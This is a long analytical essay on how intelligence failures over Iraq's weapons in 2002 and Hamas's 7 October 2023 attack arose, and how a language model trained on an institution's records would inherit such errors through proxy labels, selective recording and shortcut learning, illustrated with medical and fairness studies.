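In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the March 2003 invasion, inspectors searched the country for over a year. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in the 1990s, mostly in 1991, and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

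The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about these weapons. It traced part of the error to the period before the 1991 Gulf War, when the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors were shocked by what they found after the war, and analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake. Iraq had also used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to inspectors in the 1990s, so the belief that it still had them seemed very reasonable.

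Analysts had little new evidence either way, especially after United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998. Much of the nuclear case depended on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew far more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were the wrong shape and more probably meant for artillery rockets. Iraq had used the same kind of tube in rockets for years. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, and the CIA's view prevailed. The WMD Commission later found that the tubes were for rockets.

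The biological case rested almost entirely on an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports based on what he told German intelligence. As with the truck driver in the previous section, these reports amounted to one source. American officers never questioned him properly before the war, and he turned out to have made up his story. Some CIA officers later said they had warned their leaders that he might be a fabricator. George Tenet, then the agency's director, denied receiving any such warning.

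For chemical weapons, the commission found an error in how the agencies collected their evidence. Analysts saw more and more suspicious activity at Iraqi sites in satellite pictures and took it as a sign that Iraq was producing weapons again. They did not realise that satellites had started photographing the sites more often. If a satellite photographs a depot twice a month and catches one truck, then twenty times a month and catches ten, the traffic has probably not changed.

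Analysts then based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the doubts attached to them, a practice the Senate's intelligence committee called "layering" in its 2004 report. Suppose one team is 80 per cent sure that Iraq has kept its chemists together, and a second team, taking that as given, is 80 per cent sure that the chemists are making weapons. The chance that both claims are true is only 64 per cent, but a reader of the second team's paper sees 80 per cent.

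The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the President's Daily Brief, the short paper that the agencies prepare for the president each morning. Its repetition and striking headlines made very few sources look like many.

Iraq had hidden weapons before, so analysts took the lack of direct evidence as a sign that it had become better at hiding them. This is nearly the reverse of the error over Iran, where the absence of a crackdown reassured analysts.

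The full estimate included the State Department intelligence bureau's objection to the nuclear judgment and the Energy Department's dissenting view of the tubes. The agencies published a shorter version the same month. It mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not identify them, and it stated several judgments as facts. A general model trained on public text would have had only this shorter version until 2003.

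There is still dispute over whether politicisation, the bending of assessments towards what leaders want to hear, contributed to the error. The WMD Commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but its mandate did not cover how leaders had used the intelligence. Jervis thought that pressure was not the main cause. Paul Pillar, formerly the senior analyst for the region, argued in 2006 that the administration had already decided on war and that its wishes had influenced the analysts' work less directly.

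Jervis also thought that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it.

A model trained on the files from before the invasion of Iraq would have learned to treat a failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well, so no failed inspection could have led it to conclude that the weapons didn't exist. Curveball's story also appeared repeatedly in different reports. Unless someone had labelled those reports as coming from one man, the repetition would have made the story seem better established.

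### Israel, 7 October 2023

Gunmen led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, crossed into southern Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Senior Israeli officials had believed for a decade or more that Hamas did not want another big war. They thought that losses in four rounds of fighting since 2008 had deterred it, according to The Jerusalem Post's February 2025 account of the army's inquiry into its intelligence.

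Events seemed to confirm them. In August 2022 and May 2023, a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, fought Israel while Hamas stayed out. The Israeli army also believed it had destroyed 100 kilometres of Hamas's tunnels, a large part of the network, in the fighting of May 2021. It learned during the later war that it had destroyed 25 kilometres out of 500.

Part of the problem was collection. The army had closed its own human-source operation in Gaza in 2012, leaving that work to the domestic security service, the Shin Bet. The army's inquiry also found "a decline in deep familiarity" with Hamas's culture, religion, language and history, as reported in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Hamas's leaders also deliberately reinforced the belief that they were deterred by leaving a misleading trail on the channels that Israel monitored,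 and they planned the attack by old-fashioned means.

Still, Israel had the plan itself, which the army called "Jericho Wall". It described a mass assault much like the one that followed. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel obtained it in March 2022, but Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* gives the date as 2018. The two accounts may refer to different versions, since the inquiry found that officers did not connect the 2022 document with earlier ones. If they had, they might have taken it more seriously, because a plan revised over several years is harder to dismiss as a fantasy.

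But officers did dismiss the plan as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. The army's next chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had headed both military intelligence and Southern Command, but he first heard of the Jericho Wall report two weeks after the war began, according to Ynetnews.

The best-known dissent came from V., a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200. She followed Hamas's drills and concluded that its fighters were rehearsing the plan. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, quotes an email she sent to senior officers shortly before the attack: "It is no longer a plan only on paper." A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

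Accounts of V.'s role vary. The email reads like an urgent alarm, but The Jerusalem Post reports that she and the lieutenant colonel had agreed to keep discussing the subject and that she never came close to predicting a date. She had been warning of an invasion since 2022 and none had come, so colleagues thought she was overdramatic. She was also an outsider on this question, because Unit 8200 collects intelligence and leaves threat assessment mainly to the analysis division.

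The most useful finding for anyone who wants to train a model is that Hamas came close to a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, which the army learned from captured documents and interrogations. Israel did not recognize any of these as near-attacks at the time. It raised an alarm in April 2023, but when nothing happened, officers dismissed it as a false alarm and a waste of resources, and it became a reason to doubt the next warning. The army's files therefore showed all three dates as uneventful.

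On the night before the attack, the Shin Bet noticed that Hamas operatives in Gaza had activated a number of Israeli SIM cards. Officers dismissed this because a similar number had become active at the same time a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). Hamas had nearly invaded at that time, in October 2022. The published findings quoted in these reports do not link the earlier SIM cards to that plan, but if there was a link, the officers dismissed the new activations because they resembled an earlier sign of a planned attack.

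### What Israel's inquiries have found so far

The army's inquiries of February 2025 left large gaps. In November 2025, a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and judged a few unsatisfactory. Israel National News reported the panel's main conclusion, that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. Units had gathered high-quality information that could have led to an alert if it had been analyzed professionally. The panel also found that nobody had properly investigated how the army handled Jericho Wall. According to press reports relayed by All Israel News, the panel found that nobody continuously monitored the plan after August 2022, which left what it called "a black hole".

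The army then asked another retired general, Roni Numa, to trace the reports about the plan back to 2018 (Fabian, *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas*). In July 2026, Numa publicly blamed the failure on reliance on technology (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). On 4 October 2026, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced the end of the army's October 7 investigations and gave V. a certificate of appreciation (Israel National News, *IDF Chief*, 2026).

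The army conducted all of these inquiries into itself. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no independent state inquiry, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7*, and the role of the political leaders remains in dispute. In a 55-page account published in February 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said officials had misled him and withheld critical intelligence. Israeli journalists Bergman and Robovich (2026) compared his account with other evidence in *The document Netanyahu published is full of lies and distortions* and maintain that Jericho Wall did reach him. Halevi, who has since resigned, called the failure preventable and asked for a state commission, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*.

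Outside experts disagree about whether the 2023 failure was mainly one of analysis. Hanauer and Connell argue that it was "not entirely an intelligence failure", because many junior analysts and border sentries had warned correctly and their leaders would not listen. Bar-Joseph, in his comparison, concludes that most of military intelligence was wrong in 2023, not just its chief, and he blames "intolerable conformity". The files contained many sound warnings from junior people if Hanauer and Connell are right, but few if Bar-Joseph is, in which case a model would have had to side with a small minority against nearly everyone else.

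A model trained on the army's files on 6 October would have learned that Hamas rehearses big attacks but does not carry them out. The files contained examples that supported this, including the alarm of April 2023, and the model could not have detected that they were wrong. A model that searched the files might have done better. If an officer had asked it whether Hamas's latest drills matched any known plan, it could have placed Jericho Wall next to V.'s reports within seconds. But somebody would have had to ask, and the reports would have had to be in the files. Hanauer and Connell found that Israeli intelligence shared much of its reporting informally, so some of it might have been missing.

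### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Error | Absence that supported the belief | Contrary view already in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Miss | Egypt had no long-range bombers | Siman-Tov's two reports |
| Iran, 1978 | Miss | The Shah had not ordered a full crackdown | Very little until November |
| Iraq, 2002 | False alarm | Nobody could find the weapons, so Iraq must have hidden them | Objections from the State and Energy Departments |
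| Israel, 2023 | Miss | Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting | The captured plan and V.'s warnings |

Analysts were too suspicious in some cases and not suspicious enough in others, so no single correction would fix all four. A model adjusted to be more suspicious would have done better on the two attacks on Israel and worse on Iraq. In all four cases, analysts had a theory that explained why something was absent, and the absence then seemed to confirm the theory. This is hard to spot in a written record, which rarely includes a document for something that did not happen.

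In three of the four cases, somebody had written down a view much closer to the truth, and the main fault was in how institutions interpreted and passed on what they had. In the Iran case, the main problem was that nobody had collected important evidence. Training a model to read the files more carefully could help with failures like the first three, but would do little when the evidence is missing. Even in the first three cases, hindsight makes the better view look easier to identify than it was, and nobody has published a count of the equally confident warnings that turned out to be wrong.

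Israel's second surprise is the most discouraging result, because no service had studied an intelligence failure more thoroughly. According to Milshtein, the trauma of 1973 shaped doctrine and training for half a century. Senior officials said in speeches for the war's fiftieth anniversary, shortly before the Hamas attack, that ways of thinking had fundamentally changed. Yet the army's inquiry in 2025 and the Agranat Commission both found that Israel had underestimated its enemy, missed warning signs and left its forces unprepared (Center for Israel Education, 2025).

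The failures of 1973 and 2023 were similar but not identical. Milshtein points out that Israeli leaders were urgently discussing a possible attack on the eve of the 1973 war, whereas in 2023 the attack itself was a surprise, along with its scale and the enemy who carried it out. Israeli analysts had studied the 1973 failure closely, but as a story about Egypt, bombers and a stubborn intelligence chief. They did not recognise the same mistake when the theory was about Hamas and most of their colleagues believed it. A model trained on the Agranat Commission's findings might likewise explain the conception accurately and still rate an attack from Gaza as "low probability".

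Remedies for earlier failures also contributed to later ones. American analysts overestimated Iraq in 2002 partly because they had underestimated it before 1991. After 1973, Israel gave the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, and the Shin Bet a larger part in collection and analysis so that assessments would not come from the army alone. The Jerusalem Post describes the closure of the army's source network in Gaza in 2012 as that policy taken too far. Israel had also set up a devil's-advocate unit to argue against accepted views, but by 2023 it was small and had almost no power.

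Zamir now wants the Israeli army to treat a surprise war as its "reference scenario" and to strike threats before they mature. This is an understandable response to the 2023 attack, and it will change what analysts write. A model trained on the army's older files would tend to miss attacks, but training it on files from the next few years may lead it to predict attacks that aren't coming.

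## How would a model learn an institution's errors from its records?

A language model trained on Israel's intelligence files on 5 October 1973 would probably have given war a "low probability", because Israeli analysts kept reaching that conclusion. Training minimises a model's error in predicting the text of the files, whether or not that text is correct. The model would therefore tend to copy errors that most analysts shared, while errors that varied from one analyst to another would tend to average out.

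### What training rewards

In training, a model receives an input x and assigns a probability to each possible output y. In the border case, x could be everything an agency wrote about an exercise, and y the label at the end of the file, "routine" or "attack". The training algorithm computes a penalty of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gave to the label in the file. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90 per cent, and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average penalty over the whole record. Predicting text works the same way, with each word in the file used as y in turn.

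Suppose the archive contains 100 exercises that look identical on paper, and analysts called 90 of them routine. The model has to give all 100 the same probability of "routine". If that probability is 99 per cent, the average penalty is 0.47, because the ten exceptions carry such large penalties. At 50 per cent it is 0.69. The average is lowest, at 0.33, when the probability is exactly 90 per cent. In general, if a fraction q of matching cases carries a label and the model gives that label probability p, the average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. An ideal model therefore reproduces the frequencies in the record for every kind of case.

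What the model learns depends on what y stands for in the formula. It learns how often analysts wrote "routine" about such an exercise if y is their verdict, and how often such an exercise hid an attack if y is what the neighbour did next. An agency goes wrong if it trains a model on verdicts and treats its answers as predictions of events. The verdict is then a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) calls the true outcome Y and the proxy Y′, and treats a model trained on the proxy as an estimate of E[Y′|X], the average value of the proxy given the inputs. More files of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the proxy.

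Developers also train current models by rewarding correct answers, which can teach them more than imitation can. This requires a way to tell which answers are correct. A program can check a mathematical proof, but for an exercise in 1998, the agency's staff would have to find out what happened afterwards. If they copied the answer from the old assessment instead, the reward would teach the model to agree with the analysts.

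### A thousand exercises

Suppose an archive covers 1,000 exercises, 20 of which preceded attacks. Analysts predicted an attack ten times and were right four times.

| | Attack followed | No attack followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts predicted an attack | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Analysts said "routine" | 16 | 974 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A model that imitates the analysts perfectly is right in 978 cases, or 97.8 per cent, yet it misses 16 of the 20 attacks. A model that always predicts "no attack" would miss all 20 but be right in 98.0 per cent of cases, so it would score higher on accuracy.

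The ranking changes when we compare costs. The earlier prices were $1 million for a call-up and $100 million for being caught unprepared. If a call-up prevents all of that damage, the analysts' ten call-ups and 16 misses cost $1.61 billion, and the stamp costs $2 billion. Calling up reserves for every exercise would cost only $1 billion, though an army that mobilised a thousand times would probably stop taking the order seriously.

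The agency would never discover the 16 misses if it used its own verdicts as the answer key, because the imitator would then score 100 per cent. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers put the same labelling errors into the training and test data, and models appeared to perform well even with 25 per cent of the labels wrong. The researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had introduced the errors themselves, but an agency would have no list of its own errors.

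A model does not learn every error in its training records. Suppose 100 exercises involved bridging equipment and all of them preceded attacks, but tired analysts mislabelled ten of them at random. The model learns to predict an attack with 90 per cent probability for such exercises, so its most likely answer is right every time and it is more accurate than the analysts. Mistakes that differ from one analyst to the next tend to cancel out like this. But if all the analysts believe that the neighbour would never attack before harvest, they will mislabel every attack in the spring, and the model will have no correct labels for those attacks to learn from.

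The full text of an archive gives a language model more information than a column of labels would. The archive probably includes reports from the morning after each attack, and a capable model might connect them with the assessment from the day before. But it does not need to make that connection to predict the old assessments word by word.

### When nobody was looking

Replacing verdicts with outcomes would remove the proxy, but the inputs can be biased too. For example, the 1,000 exercises could be divided between two equally dangerous regions, with the agency watching Region A closely and Region B hardly at all.

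| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 500 | 500 |
| Attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks with an advance report | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless exercises with a report | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of attack after a report | 8 in 28 (29%) | 2 in 7 (29%) |
| Chance of attack with no report | 2 in 472 (0.42%) | 8 in 493 (1.62%) |

A report means the same thing in both regions, but the absence of one is much more reassuring in Region A, where someone would probably have noticed an attack coming, than in Region B. When there was no report, a model trained on Region A and used in Region B would put the risk at 0.42 per cent, just over a quarter of the true figure. A model trained on both regions without region labels would put it at 1.04 per cent (10 in 965), which is too high for Region A and too low for Region B. A model can learn the difference if its training data include the region and the outcomes,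 but an agency that neglects a region is also likely to keep poor records of what happened there.

In selective recording, an institution records events only where it looked, so the missing entries are not random. Statisticians study a version of this under the name "selective labels". In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), each case has a true label, and a decision-maker chooses D = 1 or D = 0. The dataset contains the true label if D = 1 and a blank if D = 0. The standard example is bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records cannot show whether he would have missed it if released.

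Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions, cites evidence that uneven testing systematically biases training labels. It also cites evidence that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can give a very inaccurate estimate of how well it will do with everyone else. An agency that evaluated its model only on Region A would have the same problem.

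The blanks are harder to correct for if the decision-maker knew something that is not in the file, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses. Suppose an officer sends a drone over one exercise and not another because an informant sounded frightened on the telephone. The two exercises look the same in the file, but the one she checked was more dangerous, so a model that fills in the blank from the checked case will overstate the risk of the other.

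A model can learn from missing entries in hospital records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, studied the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. The database usually contained a zero for anything that was unmeasured or assumed to be normal. For heart rate, 91 per cent of patients had a zero, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. The model learned that patients without a certain kidney-related blood test were at lower risk, probably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well.

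That lesson was sensible in those hospitals, but it would be dangerous in a hospital that had run out of test kits. It would have been just as misleading if applied to the American files on Iran in 1978, which had little on the mosques because officials had avoided the clerics.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show why giving a model more information doesn't always help. If two people have the same number of past arrests and neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will use the address to raise their score when it should lower it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information improves predictions when the proxy (here, arrests) differs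 from the truth (crimes committed) only by random noise. If the extra information is related to the proxy and the truth in opposite directions, leaving it out gives better predictions of the truth.

The same could happen with two neighbouring armies that have each set off five alarms in ten years. The agency watches the first constantly and the second only occasionally, so the second has probably done more to cause alarm. But a model trained to predict alarms would rate the first as the greater danger.

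### Attacks that a warning prevented

Even a complete log of outcomes doesn't show what would have happened if the agency and its government had not acted. Suppose a neighbour sets up field hospitals near the border during 40 exercises and would attack after 20 of them if nobody responded. The agency warns each time, the army visibly calls up its reserves, and the neighbour cancels 15 of the attacks. The files record five attacks and 35 false alarms. A model trained on them would put the chance of an attack at 12.5 per cent, but without a call-up it is 50 per cent. If commanders rely on the lower figure and stop calling up reserves, the risk will rise to 50 per cent.

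Israel's alarm in the spring of 1973 may be a real example, if Sadat did postpone an attack then. But an agency can't just relabel its false alarms as successes. Anyone who raises a false alarm can claim it scared the enemy off, and a model trained on such claims would predict too many attacks. To label these cases properly, the agency would need evidence from the other side, such as the captured documents that revealed Hamas's near-invasions of 2022 and 2023.

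A famous medical example of this problem comes from the mid-1990s, when researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of their programs, which learned rules that people could read, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the data did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors considered them so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. Asthma patients probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and got help faster, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the case. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their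 death rate.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the rule, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. The researchers caught it because they could read it and doctors knew that asthma was dangerous. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team decided not to use the networks on patients because, although they knew how to fix the asthma problem, nobody could tell what similar rules the networks had learned.

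Their caution seems justified. Caruana and colleagues later built an accurate model that people could read, and it showed the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Their model added up a separate graph for each factor, so an expert could correct the asthma effect by redrawing its graph, but a large language model has no such graph to redraw.

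An intelligence agency would also find it harder than the doctors did to recognise a bad rule. The doctors already believed asthma was dangerous, so the rule surprised them. If a model had produced the rule "Egyptian build-ups end without war" in September 1973, the head of Israeli military intelligence would probably have taken it as a sign that the model worked.

### Cost in place of need

A proxy can look excellent by ordinary standards and still fail one group of people badly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost was a reasonable proxy because sick people usually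 cost more and insurers already had the figures.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent by predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care, and lower spending counted as better health in the program's scores. Closing the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

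Many standard checks would have missed this. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and cleared the model. In the border example, the analysts' verdict similarly looks like an excellent proxy because it agrees with the outcome 97.8 per cent of the time, but nearly three-quarters of its errors are missed attacks.

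Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the label caused the bias by training three new models on the same patients, changing only what the models predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it was chronic conditions. The program's manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

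Human review helped much less. Doctors could consult patients' records and had a say in who enrolled, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9 per cent. As Obermeyer and colleagues conclude, the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

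This is the most encouraging of the medical cases, because changing the label removed most of the error without any new statistical technique. But the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results in its files, which made a better label. Even a diagnosis can be partly a proxy. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that it may reflect a clinician's judgement rather than standard criteria. An intelligence agency's files may contain many verdicts but only an incomplete record of what happened next.

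### Does wide general training dilute the error?

A critic could object that a general model is also trained on the work of many outsiders, so a few thousand slanted reports should have little effect on it.

This reasoning is weak because, in the formula, the model's answer depends on p(y|x), and therefore on the agency's share of the text that resembles the question, not its share of all text. Suppose the agency wrote 1,000 of the 10 million documents in the training data. If only 40 documents discuss one small neighbour's exercises, and the agency wrote 30 of them, three-quarters of the relevant text contains its view. A question phrased in the agency's own style ("We assess that...") could favour its view even more, because fewer other people write like that.

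The objection is strongest for general training, because declassified reports make up so little of the text. Nobody seems to have measured their influence on a general model, but there is good evidence about state media, another institution with a slant. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched large collections of web text that developers use for training. State media made up 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, but 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian pages and 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur ones. Some of these state media pages come from independent public broadcasters, but in Belarusian and Uyghur almost three-fifths come from government-controlled outlets.

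The supply of independent text that offsets an institution's account can also shrink. Among English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest increase to publishers opting out of web crawlers, which removed far more pages from independent broadcasters than from controlled ones. In some languages, the law removes independent text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about building a language model, explains that its developers filtered Russian text with special care because Russia suppresses alternative views on certain subjects, making web text disproportionately likely to contain a single, state-approved view.

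In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to show that government control of the media already influences models through their training data. Models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues describe this comparison as correlational, so something else about those countries could explain it. Other evidence in the paper is more direct. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. Further training on Chinese state-coordinated text also made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

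The Chinese result counts against the dilution argument, because a small share of the pages evidently does not guarantee a small effect. State media accounted for only about 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages that Li and colleagues examined. That figure covers only pages on the outlets' own websites, so copies elsewhere would raise it. But state media publish in volume and want people to repeat what they say, which is not true of agencies writing secret assessments. An institution's slant can therefore survive general training, but an intelligence agency's slant would probably survive less well.

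**Further training.** Dilution is weaker here because, although the model keeps much of what it learned earlier, every adjustment moves its answers towards the agency's. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which even small amounts of ideologically slanted training data shifted a model's positions, including on topics the data did not cover. Those experiments concerned political opinions, so they don't show how far a model's estimate of an attack would move.

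A model's general knowledge might still help it to recognise bad labels. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained general models further on labelled texts and then ranked held-out examples by loss, which is higher when the model gives the label a lower probability. The examples with the highest loss were often mislabelled. This simple method clearly beat more complicated ones, but errors made by people were harder to find than errors that a computer had inserted at random.

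A shared blind spot could even make the method flag correct labels ahead of wrong ones. Suppose the files on the 20 attacks in the border example resemble each other and nothing else in the archive. Analysts labelled four of them attacks and 16 routine, so the trained model gives "attack" a probability of 20 per cent for each file. The penalty is 1.61 for each of the four correct labels and 0.22 for each of the 16 wrong ones. A reviewer who started at the top of the list would see the four correct warnings first and might well change them to "routine". Current models know far more than those of 2022, and one that compared the files with outside history might notice the problem, but it would then have to disagree with the labels it had just learned to predict.

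**Retrieval** is the route that agencies can use most readily. In early 2026, AI companies' models were already helping to analyse targets in Iran, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. In May, the Pentagon signed seven more agreements to put AI systems on the American military's classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW.

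General knowledge does not reliably outweigh the documents. Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreign readers. The models' training data almost certainly included the opposing claims, because disputes such as the one over Crimea are widely covered from every side.

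Some government systems deliberately limit how much a model relies on general knowledge. Fortune (2026) describes secure retrieval systems in which sensitive documents stay in a walled-off library and a commercial model works more like a processing engine. Such systems can separate what the model "knows" from what it looks up, so the answer depends heavily on what the agency has put in the library. If nobody adds the inquiry reports and the foreign newspapers, the model's broad training, which the objection relies on, may hardly affect the answer.

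## What do experiments show about models that learn the wrong cue?

A model can learn a blind spot even when every label in its training record is correct. If an agency labeled each exercise in its archive with what really happened, the model could still rely on the phrase "annual exercise", the shortcut from the first section, instead of on what the tanks were doing.

Researchers have studied this kind of error for years, mostly with pictures, hospital records and general text. They have found it in both small and very large models, and ordinary tests often miss it. None of their experiments used intelligence files, so the results apply to an agency's archive only by analogy.

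### Three ways for conditions to change

Let x again stand for the evidence about an exercise, and let y stand for what followed, an attack or nothing. The training data have a joint distribution with two equivalent forms:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each kind of evidence is, p(y) is how common attacks are, p(y|x) is the chance of an attack given the evidence, and p(x|y) is how often the evidence appears before an attack, or before a routine exercise.

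In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose 95 per cent of the exercises in the archive took place on land, and next year half of them will be at sea. Each warning sign still means the same thing, but the model was trained on few exercises at sea. An agency can notice this shift without waiting for outcomes, because the new reports look different from the old ones.

In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, a more aggressive government might take power in the neighbouring country and attack more often, while its army prepares for attacks in the same way as before. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes because the same evidence now means something different. The neighbour might learn that late fuel deliveries reveal its attacks, and start stockpiling fuel months ahead. The table applies both changes to the earlier example, in which 3 per cent of exercises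 hid an attack.

| Per 1,000 exercises | Old conditions | Label shift: more attacks | Concept shift: hidden fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 30 | 200 | 30 |
| Attacks with fuel deliveries | 24 | 160 | 3 |
| Routine exercises with deliveries | 194 | 160 | 194 |
| All exercises with deliveries | 218 | 320 | 197 |
| Chance of attack after deliveries | 11% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Chance of attack without deliveries | 0.8% | 5.9% | 3.4% |

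After the label shift, a model trained on the old conditions would estimate an 11 per cent chance of attack following a delivery, when the true chance is 50 per cent. But the shift also changes how often deliveries occur: they now come before 32 per cent of exercises instead of 22. If deliveries still precede 80 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of routine exercises, the new attack rate p must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.32, which gives 20 per cent. An analyst could work this out before the first attack.

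The concept shift barely changes how often deliveries occur. They come before 197 exercises per thousand instead of 218, which at ten exercises a year is a difference of one delivery every five years. The neighbour could remove even that difference by ordering some extra fuel for harmless exercises. But 27 of the 30 attacks now come without deliveries, where the old model puts the risk at 0.8 per cent. Only outcomes can reveal the change, so the agency's first good evidence that the rule had stopped working would be an attack, after a wait of about three years.

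Egypt's lack of long-range bombers was no longer a good sign of peace after Sadat ordered plans for a limited war in late 1972. Israel could not have learned this from its older files.

### Birds, X-rays and sepsis

The best-known demonstration of a shortcut uses photographs of birds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placed pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in this "Waterbirds" set showed a waterbird on land. After standard training, a neural network classified every training image correctly and got 97.3 per cent of new images right on average, but only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

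The errors barely show in the average because the cases are so rare, as with the missed attacks in the border case. The network's perfect training score was not reassuring either, since a large network can memorise 56 pictures without learning what a waterbird looks like.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in text. Their model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The people who wrote the examples had often used words such as "never" in the contradictions, which gave the model an easy cue. It scored 82.5 per cent on average and 65.7 per cent on the group of examples where it did worst. Training that concentrated on the worst group raised the lowest scores considerably, but the researchers had to know in advance which cue was misleading.

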